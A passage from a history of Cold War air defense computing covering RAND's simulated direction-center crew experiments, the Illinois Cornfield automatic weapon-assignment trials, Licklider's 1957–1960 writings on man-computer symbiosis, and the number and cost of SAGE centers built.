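To take off, the missile also had to receive a direction, a speed and an altitude within a limited time. Every ten additional bits that must have particular values make an accident about a thousand times rarer, so a wait of two minutes becomes one of about 34 hours. The team concluded that noise would make a missile rise into its firing position and then abort, but would almost certainly not launch it. Two weeks after Earnest published the analysis, a missile rose and aborted in this way. He then had to lead a committee to fix the problem, which it did easily by making the box shut down when the second line failed as well.

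## Experiments with air defense crews and automatic control, 1952 to 1960

In 1955, Boehmer and Wieser asked how much a track monitor helped the computer, which was a question about one job on one machine. Researchers elsewhere ran experiments on broader questions. Psychologists at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica studied how much a crew could improve at using manual equipment without changing it. A laboratory at the University of Illinois built a model of naval air defense in which a computer could choose targets and direct fighters by itself, and ran it with and without human help. Neither group used SAGE's equipment, so their results apply to SAGE only by analogy.

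### A direction center behind a billiard room

In August 1950 John Kennedy, a psychologist and consultant to RAND, suggested that RAND study how people behave as parts of systems that include machines. RAND set up its Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951. By that autumn two more psychologists, Robert Chapman and William Biel, and a mathematician, Allen Newell, were working with Kennedy at the back of the Santa Monica Billiard Room.

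*The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, says the psychologists chose air defense because RAND's electronics division was already interested in it. *An analysis of the decision-making functions of a simulated air defense direction* (Sweetland and Haythorn, 1961) attributes the choice to the Air Force's disappointment with the first direction centers. It argues that because the hardware was excellent, the fault had to lie in how people used it. The WHIPSTOCK exercise casts doubt on that argument, since the radars never detected half the raids on Hanford. But the crews were the part of the problem that psychologists could address.

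The team built a close copy of the direction center at Tacoma, Washington, and partial copies of three early-warning stations that reported to it. They had no radar, so they computed the radar picture in advance and printed it. Baum's 1981 company history, *The System Builders*, describes aircraft appearing as patterns of 1s and 8s on a continuous, backlit strip of paper that moved forward every 30 seconds to imitate a turn of the antenna. Simulating 100 minutes of air defense with eight radars required 1,600 of these pictures and 80 teletype messages timed to match. A library of some 800 flights took 80,000 punched cards and 1,500 hours of work by people and calculating machines.

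The simulated radar picture was coarser than a real one because an aircraft at 480 knots moved four nautical miles between sheets, twice as far as it would between sweeps of a typical search radar. But the experimenters knew where every aircraft was supposed to be, and the simulated bomber flights did not depend on the weather.

| Run | Dates | Crew | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | February 4 to June 8, 1952 | 28 college students | Study how a complex organization behaves |
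| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | Air Force crew | Repeat the study with a military crew, adding a simulated neighboring center and control center |
| Cobra | February 1954, about five weeks | Air Force crew | Introduce the laboratory's new staff to the work |
| Cogwheel | From June 17, 1954, two weeks | Air Force crew | Teach officers of one air division how to train their own crews |

Only the Casey and Cowboy experiments began as research. By the time of Cobra, the Air Force had already hired RAND to turn the laboratory's methods into a training program.

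### Getting used to the load

The students in Casey kept up with the traffic no matter how much the experimenters increased it. Baum reports that they did better than the professional crews the team had watched in the field. The Cowboy crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks, and the experimenters made the problems harder at intervals. This crew, too, eventually handled raids that Marzocco thought it could not have handled without the practice.

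The crews took the battles seriously. During an attack, the room grew louder and men stood up. Some slept badly and dreamed of bombers coming in with no fighter free to meet them. One officer slipped off a platform during an attack and broke his leg. The experimenters did not find out for about ten minutes because the rest of the crew kept working. He was back the next day in a cast, saying that they couldn't get along without him.

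The crews learned to ignore unimportant traffic, which could let each plotter follow more aircraft. For example, a plotter who makes six marks a minute can update only six tracks every minute. If only three of 12 aircraft matter, the plotter can mark those three every minute and the other nine every three minutes, still making six marks a minute. The plotter then follows twice as many aircraft and keeps the important tracks as current as before.

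Training of this kind does not eliminate saturation, because the plotter still makes only six marks a minute. But a crew that treats every track alike becomes saturated much sooner than necessary.

The experimenters recorded the crew's actions during a session. Right afterward they told the whole crew how the battle had gone and discussed it with them, without grading or criticizing individuals. Collecting and processing this much data took enough work that Chapman (1955) devoted a separate paper to it, *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments--III*.

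In 1959 Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and Biel published their account of all four crews, *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*. They called the training principles their "off-the-top" findings. More broadly, they concluded that a complex system performs as well as it should only if its designers and managers allow for flexibility in how it operates, and that they can get this flexibility from the ability of people in organizations to learn. They made sense of the crews' behavior by thinking of an organization as an adaptive organism. The Valley committee had used the same comparison in 1950 to argue for mechanization.

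If the RAND team was right, SAGE's designers were giving up some of the crews' ability to adapt. A manual crew could agree after one session to stop plotting outbound airliners and try it in the next, while a SAGE crew might have to wait months for a new version of the computer program. The experiments can't show how much this mattered, because none of the four crews had a computer to work with.

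The RAND experiments are weak evidence about why the crews improved. Every crew trained under the same combination of conditions, including realistic raids, frequent practice, rising difficulty and quick feedback. To separate the effects of these conditions, RAND would have needed crews that practiced without feedback, or that faced the heaviest raids in the first week. The comparison between the students and the professionals they outperformed is also weak, because the professionals had been working in real stations on different problems.

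*Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's 2014 conference paper, also objects that the psychologists had to keep intervening in the system they were observing to keep the simulation going. It argues that they learned a lot about how to simulate air defense but little about how best to organize people and machines. The 1959 account is fairly open about this, and presents the work as a search, with the mistakes and changes of method left in.

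Twenty-eight students learned to run a direction center under increasing loads with no new equipment. This result is surprising, though nobody can say which part of the training produced it.

### The System Training Program

Fourteen officers from Air Defense Command headquarters came to watch Cowboy, including the vice-commander, Major General Frederick Smith. In May 1953 a joint study group recommended that the command train all its crews this way as soon as practicable. Air Force headquarters wanted a field test in one division before committing itself. In August it gave RAND $1.2 million and fourteen months to adapt the program for the 27th Air Division in southern California.

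Paper strips were inadequate for real radar stations, so RAND's engineers designed a machine that read spots from 70-millimeter film and turned them into blips on the station's own scopes. The crew could switch quickly from the exercise back to real radar data. Programmers built up a library of flights, including the places where each radar would stop detecting an aircraft, and an IBM 701 computer calculated every blip for every station over a two-hour problem. For the defending fighters, the stations used a separate target generator that responded to the crew's orders. Baum mentions that, unrealistically, bombers the crew had shot down kept moving across the scope because the film could not erase them.

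RAND installed the program at Boron, California, in August 1954, and the Air Force began testing it almost at once. The equipment failed and had to be modified, but it passed a second test a year later. By May 1956 seven air divisions had the program, and each received two new problems a month, based on its geography, air traffic and training needs.

These tests established that the equipment worked in the field, but not whether trained crews stopped more bombers. Marzocco wrote that the training program was clearly working, and he named four generals who had seen it and recognized its importance, but he gave no before-and-after scores. He was also writing for RAND's own staff about a program that had grown from a laboratory of fewer than six people into a division with a $13.2 million contract.

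SAGE made training more urgent. It took over much of the manual crews' work, but according to Marzocco it increased the need for personnel and required more skill from each person and closer teamwork. RAND and Lincoln Laboratory began discussing training for SAGE in 1954. In the spring of 1955 RAND agreed both to adapt the computer program to each new center and to train the people who would work with it. RAND's trustees felt this conflicted with the corporation's main purpose and soon approved a separate company, the System Development Corporation, to do the work.

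SAGE was convenient for exercises because the computer could process simulated and live data at the same time, so a center could practice while still defending its sector. In October 1956 the training was still being planned, and the programs for the centers themselves were badly behind schedule. Baum says the System Training Program was still exercising military crews in 1981. Customers evidently valued it, but its long use does not show that anyone measured how much it helped.

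### Cornfield

The Control Systems Laboratory at the University of Illinois focused on the machine's role. It built Cornfield, a working model of air defense for a group of ships. *The Secret Shack*, a page from the laboratory's history, traces the name to the oddity of developing a Navy system amid so much Illinois corn. Parts of the design later went into the Naval Tactical Data System, the US Navy's shipboard computer system.

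Cornfield's designers expected automatic tracking to produce so much accurate data that people would need a computer's help in acting on it. In 1955 two members of the laboratory, J. N. Snyder and L. D. Fosdick, wrote a program to provide that help. It ran on ILLIAC, the university's general-purpose computer, whose fast memory held 1,024 words. Murray (1957), in *Evaluation of the ICON I (JNS) Control Program*, explains what it did:

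1. A separate computer tracked the aircraft and sent the tracks to ILLIAC.
2. ILLIAC gave each approaching aircraft a threat number. When the number passed a set threshold, the aircraft needed a weapon.
3. ILLIAC searched all the available weapons and kept the best of each type. There were four types: fighters already on patrol, fighters on the carrier's deck, long-range Talos missiles, and "guns," a category that could also stand for shorter-range missiles.
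4. It compared these four candidates by their distance from the target, multiplying each distance by a weight that the staff had set beforehand.
5. It calculated steering orders for the chosen weapon.

In one of Murray's cases, the target is just over 140 miles from the carrier. The program assigns the target to a patrolling fighter if the fighter is within about 155 miles of it, which is 1.1 times the carrier's distance. Otherwise, a fighter takes off from the carrier.

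SAGE left threat evaluation and weapon assignment to the Senior Director, the Weapons Director and their colleagues. In Cornfield, a program did these jobs, and the weights and thresholds that people chose before the battle largely determined what it did. If a fighter missed during the battle, someone still had to change its mission and raise the target's threat number so that the program would assign another weapon.

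To save space, the program used a crude method. It chose weapons by their present distance from the target, without first calculating where each interception would take place, so it could not predict whether an aircraft outside a missile's range would later come within range.

Murray thought it was very hard to measure how good such decisions were. The outcome of a war game depends on tactics, execution and chance, and nobody had a reliable way to separate them. Comparing the program with ideal play was no easier, he pointed out, because if anyone had known the ideal tactics in detail, the laboratory could have programmed them. He judged this program mostly on paper, since it was simple enough for him to predict every decision.

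### With people and without them

In a 1958 experiment called ARTFUL, the laboratory ran Cornfield with varying degrees of human intervention. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960) reports that the system generally did very well whether it ran fully automatically or with some help from people.

ARTFUL's "heavy" load was 22 aircraft, and only 10 of them were heading for the defended area. If the computer already stops almost everything, operators can improve very little, so this result does not show that they were unnecessary.

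Sinaiko and Shpiner then removed the human operators and varied the load instead. Cornfield had to protect a circle 20 miles across, with radar that reached 125 miles. Three to six fighters waited on a ring 30 miles from the center, and a computer running an improved program, ICON II, sent them out and brought them back. The attackers followed half-hour scripts of prearranged raids. ARTFUL, with 22 aircraft, served as the light load, and the researchers added aircraft to make scripts of 29 and 37. They ran every combination four times, for a total of 96 runs.

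| Load | Killed by 3 fighters | Killed by 4 fighters | Killed by 6 fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 22 aircraft | 68% | 77% | 91% |
| Moderate, 29 aircraft | 62% | 77% | 87% |
| Heavy, 37 aircraft | 57% | 69% | 85% |

Adding fighters helped at every load, and most when the load was heavy. An average of two attackers reached the protected circle with three fighters, one with four, and none with six, even under the heaviest of these loads.

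The laboratory also had a much harder script, from an experiment called CAREFUL that compared people and the computer under heavy load. It sent 60 aircraft toward the protected circle in three waves of 20. In ten fully automatic runs with six fighters, Cornfield shot down an average of 41 and let 19 through. Sinaiko and Shpiner do not report how crews did against the same script. That comparison would matter most, because the computer's results here left plenty of room for improvement.

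Even so, a person might not have improved on it much. To stop all 60, each fighter would have had to make ten kills in half an hour. Some of the 19 probably got through because there were too few fighters, regardless of who assigned them. Murray had described this difficulty.

The number of aircraft that got through depended heavily on the pattern of the attack. The 20 aircraft in the first wave came from all directions and made turns, and about seven got through. The second wave flew in groups, and only about two got through, perhaps because a fighter that had reached one member of a group was already close to the next. Nearly ten got through in the third wave, which flew straight at the center. When the researchers ran the third wave alone, the result was almost the same, so the earlier waves had not simply left the fighters out of position.

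Cornfield also reassigned its fighters faster than a person could easily have done. Against the 60 aircraft it made about 124 assignments in half an hour, which is one every 15 seconds, or three for each kill. An average fighter got a new assignment every minute and a half. Simulated fighters could simply follow these orders, but with real ones an Intercept Director would have had to explain to a pilot why he was turning away from one bomber toward another, and perhaps back again.

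### Clean radar and a five-mile kill

Every attacker in these scripts gave a strong radar signal with no background noise, which removed the problem of false tracks that had so troubled the Cape Cod engineers. Cornfield's results therefore show what a computer can do once it has good tracks, but not whether people were still needed to produce them.

The rule for a kill was also generous. ILLIAC counted an aircraft as shot down, and erased it, when a fighter came within five miles. Under this rule, Whirlwind would have had 12 successes in 18 attempts in the trials of September 1952 instead of seven, because five of the misses were by a mile or two.

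The number of kills was also a poor measure of defense because it included aircraft that would never have entered the protected circle. With six fighters and the light load, Cornfield shot down about 20 of 22 aircraft, but only 10 of the 22 were headed for the circle, so about half the kills were of aircraft that would have missed it. This did no harm in a war game, but over the United States in peacetime, an aircraft passing at a distance was very likely an airliner, and Cornfield had no equivalent of SAGE's identification operators to check.

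The choice of score determined which of two arrangements looked better. In half the runs, the program kept one fighter directly over the center and could use it only for kills within 20 miles. This reduced the average number of kills from 23.3 to 21.6, but it also reduced the average number of attackers that reached the circle from 1.19 to 0.39.

The average distance at which fighters made their kills could be misleading in a similar way, because a longer distance did not always mean better defense. With only three fighters, the average rose from 29 miles under the light load to 36 under the heavy one, while the share of attackers killed fell from 68 to 57 percent. Sinaiko and Shpiner suggest that the overworked fighters were probably drawn far out and never had time to return to their stations.

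ARTFUL and CAREFUL both relied on samples of four runs, and it is unclear how much so few runs can show. Sinaiko and Shpiner made ten automatic runs against the 60 aircraft. To check whether four runs were enough, they compared the first four with all ten and found no significant difference. Because the ten included those four, the comparison was less likely to show a difference.

A rough calculation gives a better idea of the limits. In the 96 automatic runs, the number of attackers that reached the circle varied between runs of the same kind with a standard deviation of about 0.76. The difference between two averages of four runs then has a standard error of

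0.76 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.54

so a difference smaller than about one attacker could easily be chance. If each attacker carries an atomic bomb, a difference of one is not small.

Sinaiko and Shpiner warned that learning, boredom, fatigue and motivation would probably make human performance more variable, so experiments with operators would need more runs. The same caution applies to ARTFUL. Its finding that Cornfield did well with or without human intervention is compatible with operators having slightly helped or hindered the system.

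## From SAGE to man-computer symbiosis, 1957 to 1960

Licklider wrote "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking" for a study that the National Academy of Sciences was conducting with the Air Force's research command. He dated it August 20, 1957, eleven months before the first SAGE direction center opened, and did not publish it. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes at length from the typescript, which is among Licklider's papers at MIT.

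The title of Licklider's 1957 paper "The Truly SAGE System" is a pun on "sage," meaning wise. Licklider wanted to help scientists and engineers think. He proposed information centers, each with a large digital computer and a very extensive memory, and telecommunication lines between the centers for related fields. A SAGE direction center also had a large computer, people working with it at screens, and lines to neighboring centers. But SAGE's operators all took part in a single air defense procedure, while each scientist would use Licklider's system for a different purpose.

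Licklider wrote that a number of people would operate the computer "on a time-sharing basis," meaning that they would use it at the same time, each for their own work. SAGE's engineers had used the term for the fixed rotation in which their program ran its routines. Kita considers Licklider's use one of the earliest in writing with the newer meaning, two years before the MIT memo by John McCarthy that is usually credited. In 1988 Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had probably first heard of the idea from a young Briton's talk in Paris in about 1960. His own typescript had described it three years earlier, so his other memories of where his ideas came from may also be unreliable.

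The scientists would communicate with the machine by speaking into a microphone, writing with a stylus on a large flat surface that also served as the display, entering curves to compare with the computer's own graphs, or typing. Kita thinks SAGE's consoles already offered everything but speech. That seems overstated, because a SAGE operator could set switches and point a light gun at something the computer had drawn, but could not draw a curve or write a sentence.

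Licklider's system would still need programmers, maintenance staff and "impedance matchers," who would help the "thinkers" use the equipment. (In electronics, impedance matching lets a signal pass efficiently between two unlike circuits.) Licklider saw little reason to keep either the person or the machine to the jobs that seemed natural at the outset, and he recommended research on artificial intelligence partly because a somewhat humanlike machine would be easier to work with.

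### "Men aiding the machine"

On November 20 and 21, 1958, the study's committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems gave an oral report, and Licklider presented the part on "man-computer symbiosis." This is the earliest use of the phrase that Kita found. Kita credits Licklider with coining it in the committee's discussions, but Licklider told his audience that "we" had been using it, so another member may have suggested it.

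Licklider began with a joke in which the President presses a golden button, lights flash, and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. He said the Air Force should not expect such a machine soon. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years before machines could do much militarily significant thinking alone. Until then, people would have to take part in intelligence work, planning and the control of battles, so the Air Force needed research on how people and computers communicate.

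Licklider told the audience that SAGE did not help much as an example, although it was the main experience anyone had with a large system of people and machines for analyzing and controlling a situation. He said its designers had conceived it as "very largely automatic" and had brought in its many operators mainly for tasks that turned out to be impracticable for the computer. The result, he said, was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine." The first direction center had been in service for only four months, so he was judging SAGE's design, which he had known since Project Charles, rather than its performance.

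### The two aims

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) made the same case to a wider readership. It came out in March 1960 as the first article in a new journal on human factors in electronics. The Air Force was still involved, and Licklider acknowledged in a footnote that it had paid for most of the background work.

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the fig. He hoped for an equally close partnership between people and computers, which are just as unlike each other. Before discussing SAGE, he wrote that there were many man-machine systems but, as yet, no man-computer symbioses, which meant that he did not count SAGE as one.

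Licklider's first aim was to have computers help formulate problems. A programmer in 1960 had to foresee every alternative, and the computation stopped if an unforeseen one came up. This was not a serious limitation for someone who already knew exactly what to calculate, but many problems become clear only through trial and error. Licklider wanted the computer to help at that stage by exposing flaws in the reasoning or producing unexpected results.

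The second aim was to use computers for thinking in real time. To show that ordinary computing was too slow for this, Licklider asked readers to imagine directing a battle with it. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to try out in a simulation.

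SAGE had already solved that part of the problem, since a Weapons Director could get the results of a new interception calculation in seconds. But Licklider also wanted people and computers to control complex situations "without inflexible dependence on predetermined programs." SAGE fell short of this because a calculation the programmers had not foreseen might have to wait for a new version of the program.

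### Eighty-five percent

Licklider's evidence for the first aim came from watching himself work. He had looked for time-and-motion studies that broke the work of scientists or engineers into timed steps, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in his own working hours. He soon found that the main thing he did was keep records. Because a complete log would also have to include the time he spent keeping it, he settled for a rougher one.

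Licklider spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant how to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech at different ratios of speech to noise, but each experimenter had defined that ratio differently. If, for example, one had measured the peaks of the speech and another its average level, 12 decibels lower, their curves would lie 12 decibels apart even if the listeners had done equally well. Licklider spent several hours making the data comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to find out what he wanted to know.

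In 1988 he recalled a similar experience with the results of Jerry Elkind, a graduate student who had studied how people track a moving target by hand. Elkind had too many graphs to see at once, so they marked the data points with heavy blobs, laid a hundred or so sheets on the floor of a campus building and looked down from a mezzanine, and the pattern was obvious.

A simple calculation shows how much time a computer could have saved him. If it did the clerical 85 percent *k* times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go faster by a factor of

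1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85/*k*)

For *k* = 10 the speedup is about 4.3, and even an infinitely fast computer could not raise it above 6.7. If the clerical share were 70 percent, the limit would be 3.3. Licklider remembered expecting interactive computing to multiply productivity by two or three, or by "four or ten or something." By his own figure, a tenfold gain would require people to think better as well as spend less time on clerical work.

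Licklider's 85 percent figure is weak evidence about anyone else. He observed only himself, while he was writing a proposal for a thinking machine, and he decided what counted as thinking. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, and he hoped he was not typical but feared that he was. Some of the clerical work may also have helped him think, because a person who plots points by hand can notice an odd one.

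He also observed that his choice of problems had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on how much clerical work they required rather than on whether he could solve them. This is true whatever the percentage. A log of working hours cannot include the problems he never tried, so the calculation above may leave out the largest benefit.

### What each partner would do

Like Fitts and his colleagues in 1951, Licklider compared the abilities of people and machines, but he reversed their judgement that machines were better at doing many different things at once. He pointed out that a computer performed only one or a few elementary operations at a time, though very quickly and accurately, while the human nervous system has many channels active simultaneously. He added that people could change their own "program" when they learned something new.

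Licklider expected the contributions of the person and the computer to blend so completely in many tasks that an analyst could hardly separate them. For example, both might recall relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest what the person already felt inclined to do. He argued that this was not far-fetched because computers already suggested courses of action in SAGE. This is the paper's only mention of SAGE by name, and it presents the system as a precedent for symbiosis.

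Where the contributions were separable, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work between decisions. Applied to the six speech experiments, the partnership might have run like this:

1. The researcher asks whether the six experiments agree.
2. The computer finds the data and displays them, and the researcher confirms which are relevant.
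3. The researcher chooses a common measure. The computer converts the data and plots six curves.
4. The researcher sees that one curve is out of line and guesses why.
5. The computer turns the guess into a model and tests it against the data.
6. The researcher accepts the explanation, rejects it, or asks a different question.

The computer would also make simple statistical evaluations of suggested actions. It would do as much diagnosis and pattern matching as it could, but Licklider gave it a "clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

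People would also deal with very improbable situations and fill gaps where the computer had no suitable routine. Licklider warned that the many improbable events, added together, were often too likely to ignore. If a system can go wrong in 1,000 independent ways, and each has one chance in 10,000 of happening on a given day, the chance that at least one of them happens that day is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

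or nearly one in ten. Programming for each of them separately would be a lot of work for very little use.

### What was missing

Licklider wrote that neither the equipment nor the programs for this partnership existed, and he went through five things that had to improve.

A large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person at a time, so users would have to share it. If each person needed the processor for one second per minute, 60 people could use it. Licklider expected that in 10 or 15 years "thinking centers" would combine this kind of computer with the functions of a library, and a network would connect them. He had described much the same thing in "The Truly SAGE System," but in 1960 he gave it only a paragraph.

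Storing any appreciable part of the technical literature in computer memory would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. Licklider proposed storing only the most compact parts, such as numerical results and references, and leaving the rest in books, which he considered beautifully engineered. Some of the computer's memory could be permanent, which would make it cheaper.

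The computer also had to find things quickly. Licklider favored the trie, which his colleague Edward Fredkin had invented. In a trie, each letter of a name leads to the place where the computer looks up the next letter. Finding an eight-letter name takes about eight steps, while searching a list of 100,000 names one by one takes 50,000 on average. A failed trie search could still be useful, because someone who looked for Egan, J. P., and found nothing could go back a step or two and find Egan, James.

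Licklider also saw language as a problem, because people give each other goals but in 1960 had to give a computer every step. He wrote that nobody sets out from Boston for Los Angeles with a complete itinerary. Paraphrasing Wiener, he explained that travelers keep reducing the distance they have left. One solution was a program that worked out its own steps toward a goal. A simpler one, which he thought researchers had neglected, was a stock of ready-made routines that a person could call by name and combine on the spot. SAGE's operators could call up ready-made actions with their switches but could not combine them into a new procedure.

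Licklider thought input and output equipment was the least advanced of all. He praised the sophisticated displays and controls at Lincoln Laboratory, but most commercial computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. He knew of no computer equipment as convenient as a pencil and pad. He wanted a desk surface where a person could sketch a graph or write an instruction and the computer would redraw it neatly in the same place.

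For teams, he proposed a large wall display that everyone could see, supplemented by individual consoles. He reported that laboratory experiments had repeatedly found important advantages when operators coordinated through one large display, compared with the usual arrangement of separate consoles and a computer to correlate their actions. He cited no particular experiments, but if he was right, SAGE's designers lost some of these advantages when they replaced the shared plexiglass map with consoles.

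Speech was the most ambitious item. Licklider thought a military commander might have ten minutes for a critical decision and could not easily leave work to learn typing. Machines could already recognize spoken digits with 98 percent accuracy, but if the errors are independent, a machine gets a whole ten-digit number right only 82 percent of the time. Real conversation would require recognizing about 2,000 words, which he thought might take five years to achieve.

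### Semi-automatic or symbiotic

Early in the paper, Licklider distinguished symbiosis from "mechanically extended man," a phrase he took from the engineer J. D. North. In older systems, the machine extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the direction. Licklider wrote that in some large computer-centered systems, automation had replaced so many people that those who remained were "there more to help than to be helped," responsible mainly for functions that had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested that North might call such systems "humanly extended machines." Licklider considered them "semi-automatic" rather than symbiotic, meaning "systems that started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal."

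He did not name SAGE in this passage, but he put "semi-automatic" in quotation marks, and he had made the same complaint about SAGE by name in 1958. The encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, also by Kita, says he coined "man-computer symbiosis" for semi-automatic systems that include people, but in the original printing Licklider wrote that such systems were not symbiotic.

Licklider's account of SAGE's history is only partly right. In 1958 he said that its designers had conceived it as "very largely" automatic, but by 1960 he wrote "fully." The earlier wording is closer to the record, since both the Valley committee and the Air Force had asked for only partial automation in 1950. The Weapons Directors' role did not result from a failed attempt to automate their decisions. Licklider's description fits the Track Initiators and track monitors much better. He did write "mainly,"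 and if he was counting operators rather than ranking their decisions by importance, he may have been right about most of the people in the building.

A system's history is also a poor test of whether it is symbiotic. Two direction centers could be identical even if the designers of one wanted people in it from the beginning and the designers of the other had hoped to do without them. The operators would have the same screens and duties in both, so it makes little sense to call only one center symbiotic.

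Leaving the remaining jobs to people does not distinguish SAGE from Licklider's symbiosis either. In his symbiosis, people would handle rare events and fill gaps in the program. SAGE's designers had left some rare jobs to people for almost the same reason.

A better test, which fits his two aims, is whether the person can direct the work and change the question. A track monitor, who repaired tracks when the computer reported trouble, was clearly a person helping a machine. The Weapons Director was closer to symbiosis, because the computer did the calculations and the officer made the decision. Kita similarly points out that the work of SAGE's commanders and Weapons Directors involved thinking. But even a Weapons Director could choose only among the kinds of action that programmers had provided months earlier.

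Licklider didn't discuss the risks a more flexible system might pose in air defense. Engineers can check a fixed set of commands in advance, as Earnest's team did for Bomarc. If officers could string routines together during a battle, someone would have to show that no combination of them was dangerous. A scientist who tries out a bad model loses a few hours of work, so symbiosis carried much less risk in research than in a direction center.

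### An interim

Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that seemed unique to it. He mentioned a program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. To avoid arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He wrote that people would set the goals, but qualified this with "at least in the early years."

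Licklider expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. This was apparently the study he had reported on in 1958, so the estimate wasn't an independent opinion. A date of 1980 left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500," which made the estimate much less precise. He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human history.

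Kita reads "man-computer symbiosis" as opposing automation. This fits Licklider's view of the near future, in which he thought full automation of military decisions was unrealistic. But he did not claim that a partnership would always be better than a machine working alone. In 1988 he said he had differed from Minsky and McCarthy, who saw interaction with computers mainly as a convenient way to write artificial intelligence programs. He had thought the interval before machines took over would be long enough to matter.

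### Where the idea came from

Accounts differ on where Licklider's idea began. Rheingold (1985), in a popular history of computing, wrote that the seeds were "undoubtedly" planted when Licklider's group at Lincoln considered displays for air defense, but he quoted nothing from Licklider to support this. According to *Extending Interactivity* (2019), an online history, Licklider became enthusiastic about interactive computing when he encountered Clark and the TX-2 in the mid-1950s. That is too early for a fully working TX-2, though Clark may have shown him the smaller TX-0.

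The PDP-1, the first computer from Digital Equipment Corporation, also came too late to have given Licklider the original idea of man-computer symbiosis. His employer, Bolt Beranek and Newman, received the prototype in 1959, but he had proposed a shared, interactive computer in 1957 and had spoken publicly of symbiosis in 1958. In 1983 he told Rheingold that using the PDP-1 had been "a kind of religious conversion" and had opened him up to ideas about how people and machines might work together. Using it may have strengthened his conviction and shown him what computers still lacked.

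His research on hearing is a more likely motive. He went to digital computers because his models of the brain had become too much for his analog computers, and the examples in his time study come from work on speech. The first digital computer the firm bought for him, an LGP-30, was a disappointment. It took two and a half days to run a model that his analog computer had solved 30 times a second. If both did the same calculation once, the digital machine was about 6.5 million times slower, and it made mistakes. His colleague Ray Nickerson repeats a different story in *More on Licklider*, that Licklider first turned to computers to simulate how noise suppresses pain in the jaw. Nickerson could not remember who had told him this, and the story seems to date from after the move to Bolt Beranek and Newman, when Licklider had already decided that he needed a digital computer.

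The remark about Los Angeles in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" is an example of feedback toward a goal, and it reflects a small influence from Wiener's circle. Licklider could have picked up this way of thinking at the circle's weekly meetings, but he could hardly have learned there what it was like to use a computer with a screen.

The evidence for SAGE is stronger because Licklider referred to it in all three texts. He named his 1957 proposal after it, called it the main relevant experience in 1958, and used it in 1960 both as a precedent and, without naming it, as the kind of system he wanted to leave behind. In a 1962 paper that Kita quotes, he and Welden Clark explained that interaction had come early to systems like SAGE because the need for it was greater and cost was less of an obstacle. Kita concludes that SAGE inspired Licklider's network of thinking centers. This is plausible, since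 both had large computers, online users and lines between centers, but it remains an inference from the title and the resemblance. Licklider was writing for the Air Force in 1957 and may have chosen the title to catch its attention.

When Aspray and Norberg asked Licklider about "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1988, he did not credit SAGE. He said the paper "didn't come out of any particular research" and rested on measurements he had made of his own work and a general idea of dividing work into creative and routine parts. However, the interviewers had asked whether it came out of his work on libraries, not air defense, and he had misremembered when he first heard of time-sharing.

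This evidence suggests that Licklider's hearing research led him to need a computer that could help him think, and that SAGE gave him a working example to copy in some respects and criticize in others. The TX-2 and the PDP-1 were partly related influences, because Clark's way of working at a computer went back to Whirlwind, and the PDP-1's designers modeled it on his TX computers. One person could sit at the screen of these smaller machines and change the program, which no operator in a direction center could do.

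## How well SAGE worked in service, 1958 to 1983

When Licklider complained about SAGE in November 1958, the Air Force had just begun opening direction centers and was already canceling others it had planned.

### Twenty-two centers

The schedule of December 1955 called for 46 direction centers by 1961, at a cost of $1.161 billion. According to Volmar, the Air Force cut the number to 32 in August 1956, with eight separate control centers above them, and cut the direction centers to 28 in November 1957. It eventually built 22, three of them with a control center attached.

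In 1958 Air Force headquarters began dropping the less important sites to pay for "super combat centers," which would have had transistor computers hundreds of feet underground, where they had some chance of surviving a missile. Headquarters suspended that plan late in 1959. Workers had started digging at only one site, North Bay in Ontario, and the bunker there got a vacuum-tube computer instead. By the time North Bay opened in 1963, the Air Force had closed five other centers, none of which had run for more than four years. The one at Minot, North Dakota, was barely two years old and still had the empty shell of a control center beside it.

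Four more centers closed in 1966 and 1967, eight closed in 1968 and 1969, and six ran until 1983. Counting earlier closures, 17 of the 22 centers had closed by the end of 1969, which would leave five, not six. The sixth may be an unfinished center near San Francisco that the Air Force equipped with a smaller transistor computer in about 1966 and added to the network.

Three other counts, given by Earnest and colleagues at their 1998 talk, also differ. The printed program had 22 centers, Edwards thought there were 23 sectors, and James Wong, who had led SAGE programming teams, remembered 20 direction centers, four control centers and one site that was both. Some of the difference probably comes from what people chose to count, since one center, in Kansas City, began as a training site.

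Estimates of the cost vary even more. Volmar puts the total at about $11 billion, the 1998 program at $8 billion, and Edwards at anywhere from $4 billion to $12 billion. By 1962 SAGE cost $2 billion a year, more than the 1955 plan had budgeted to build twice as many centers.

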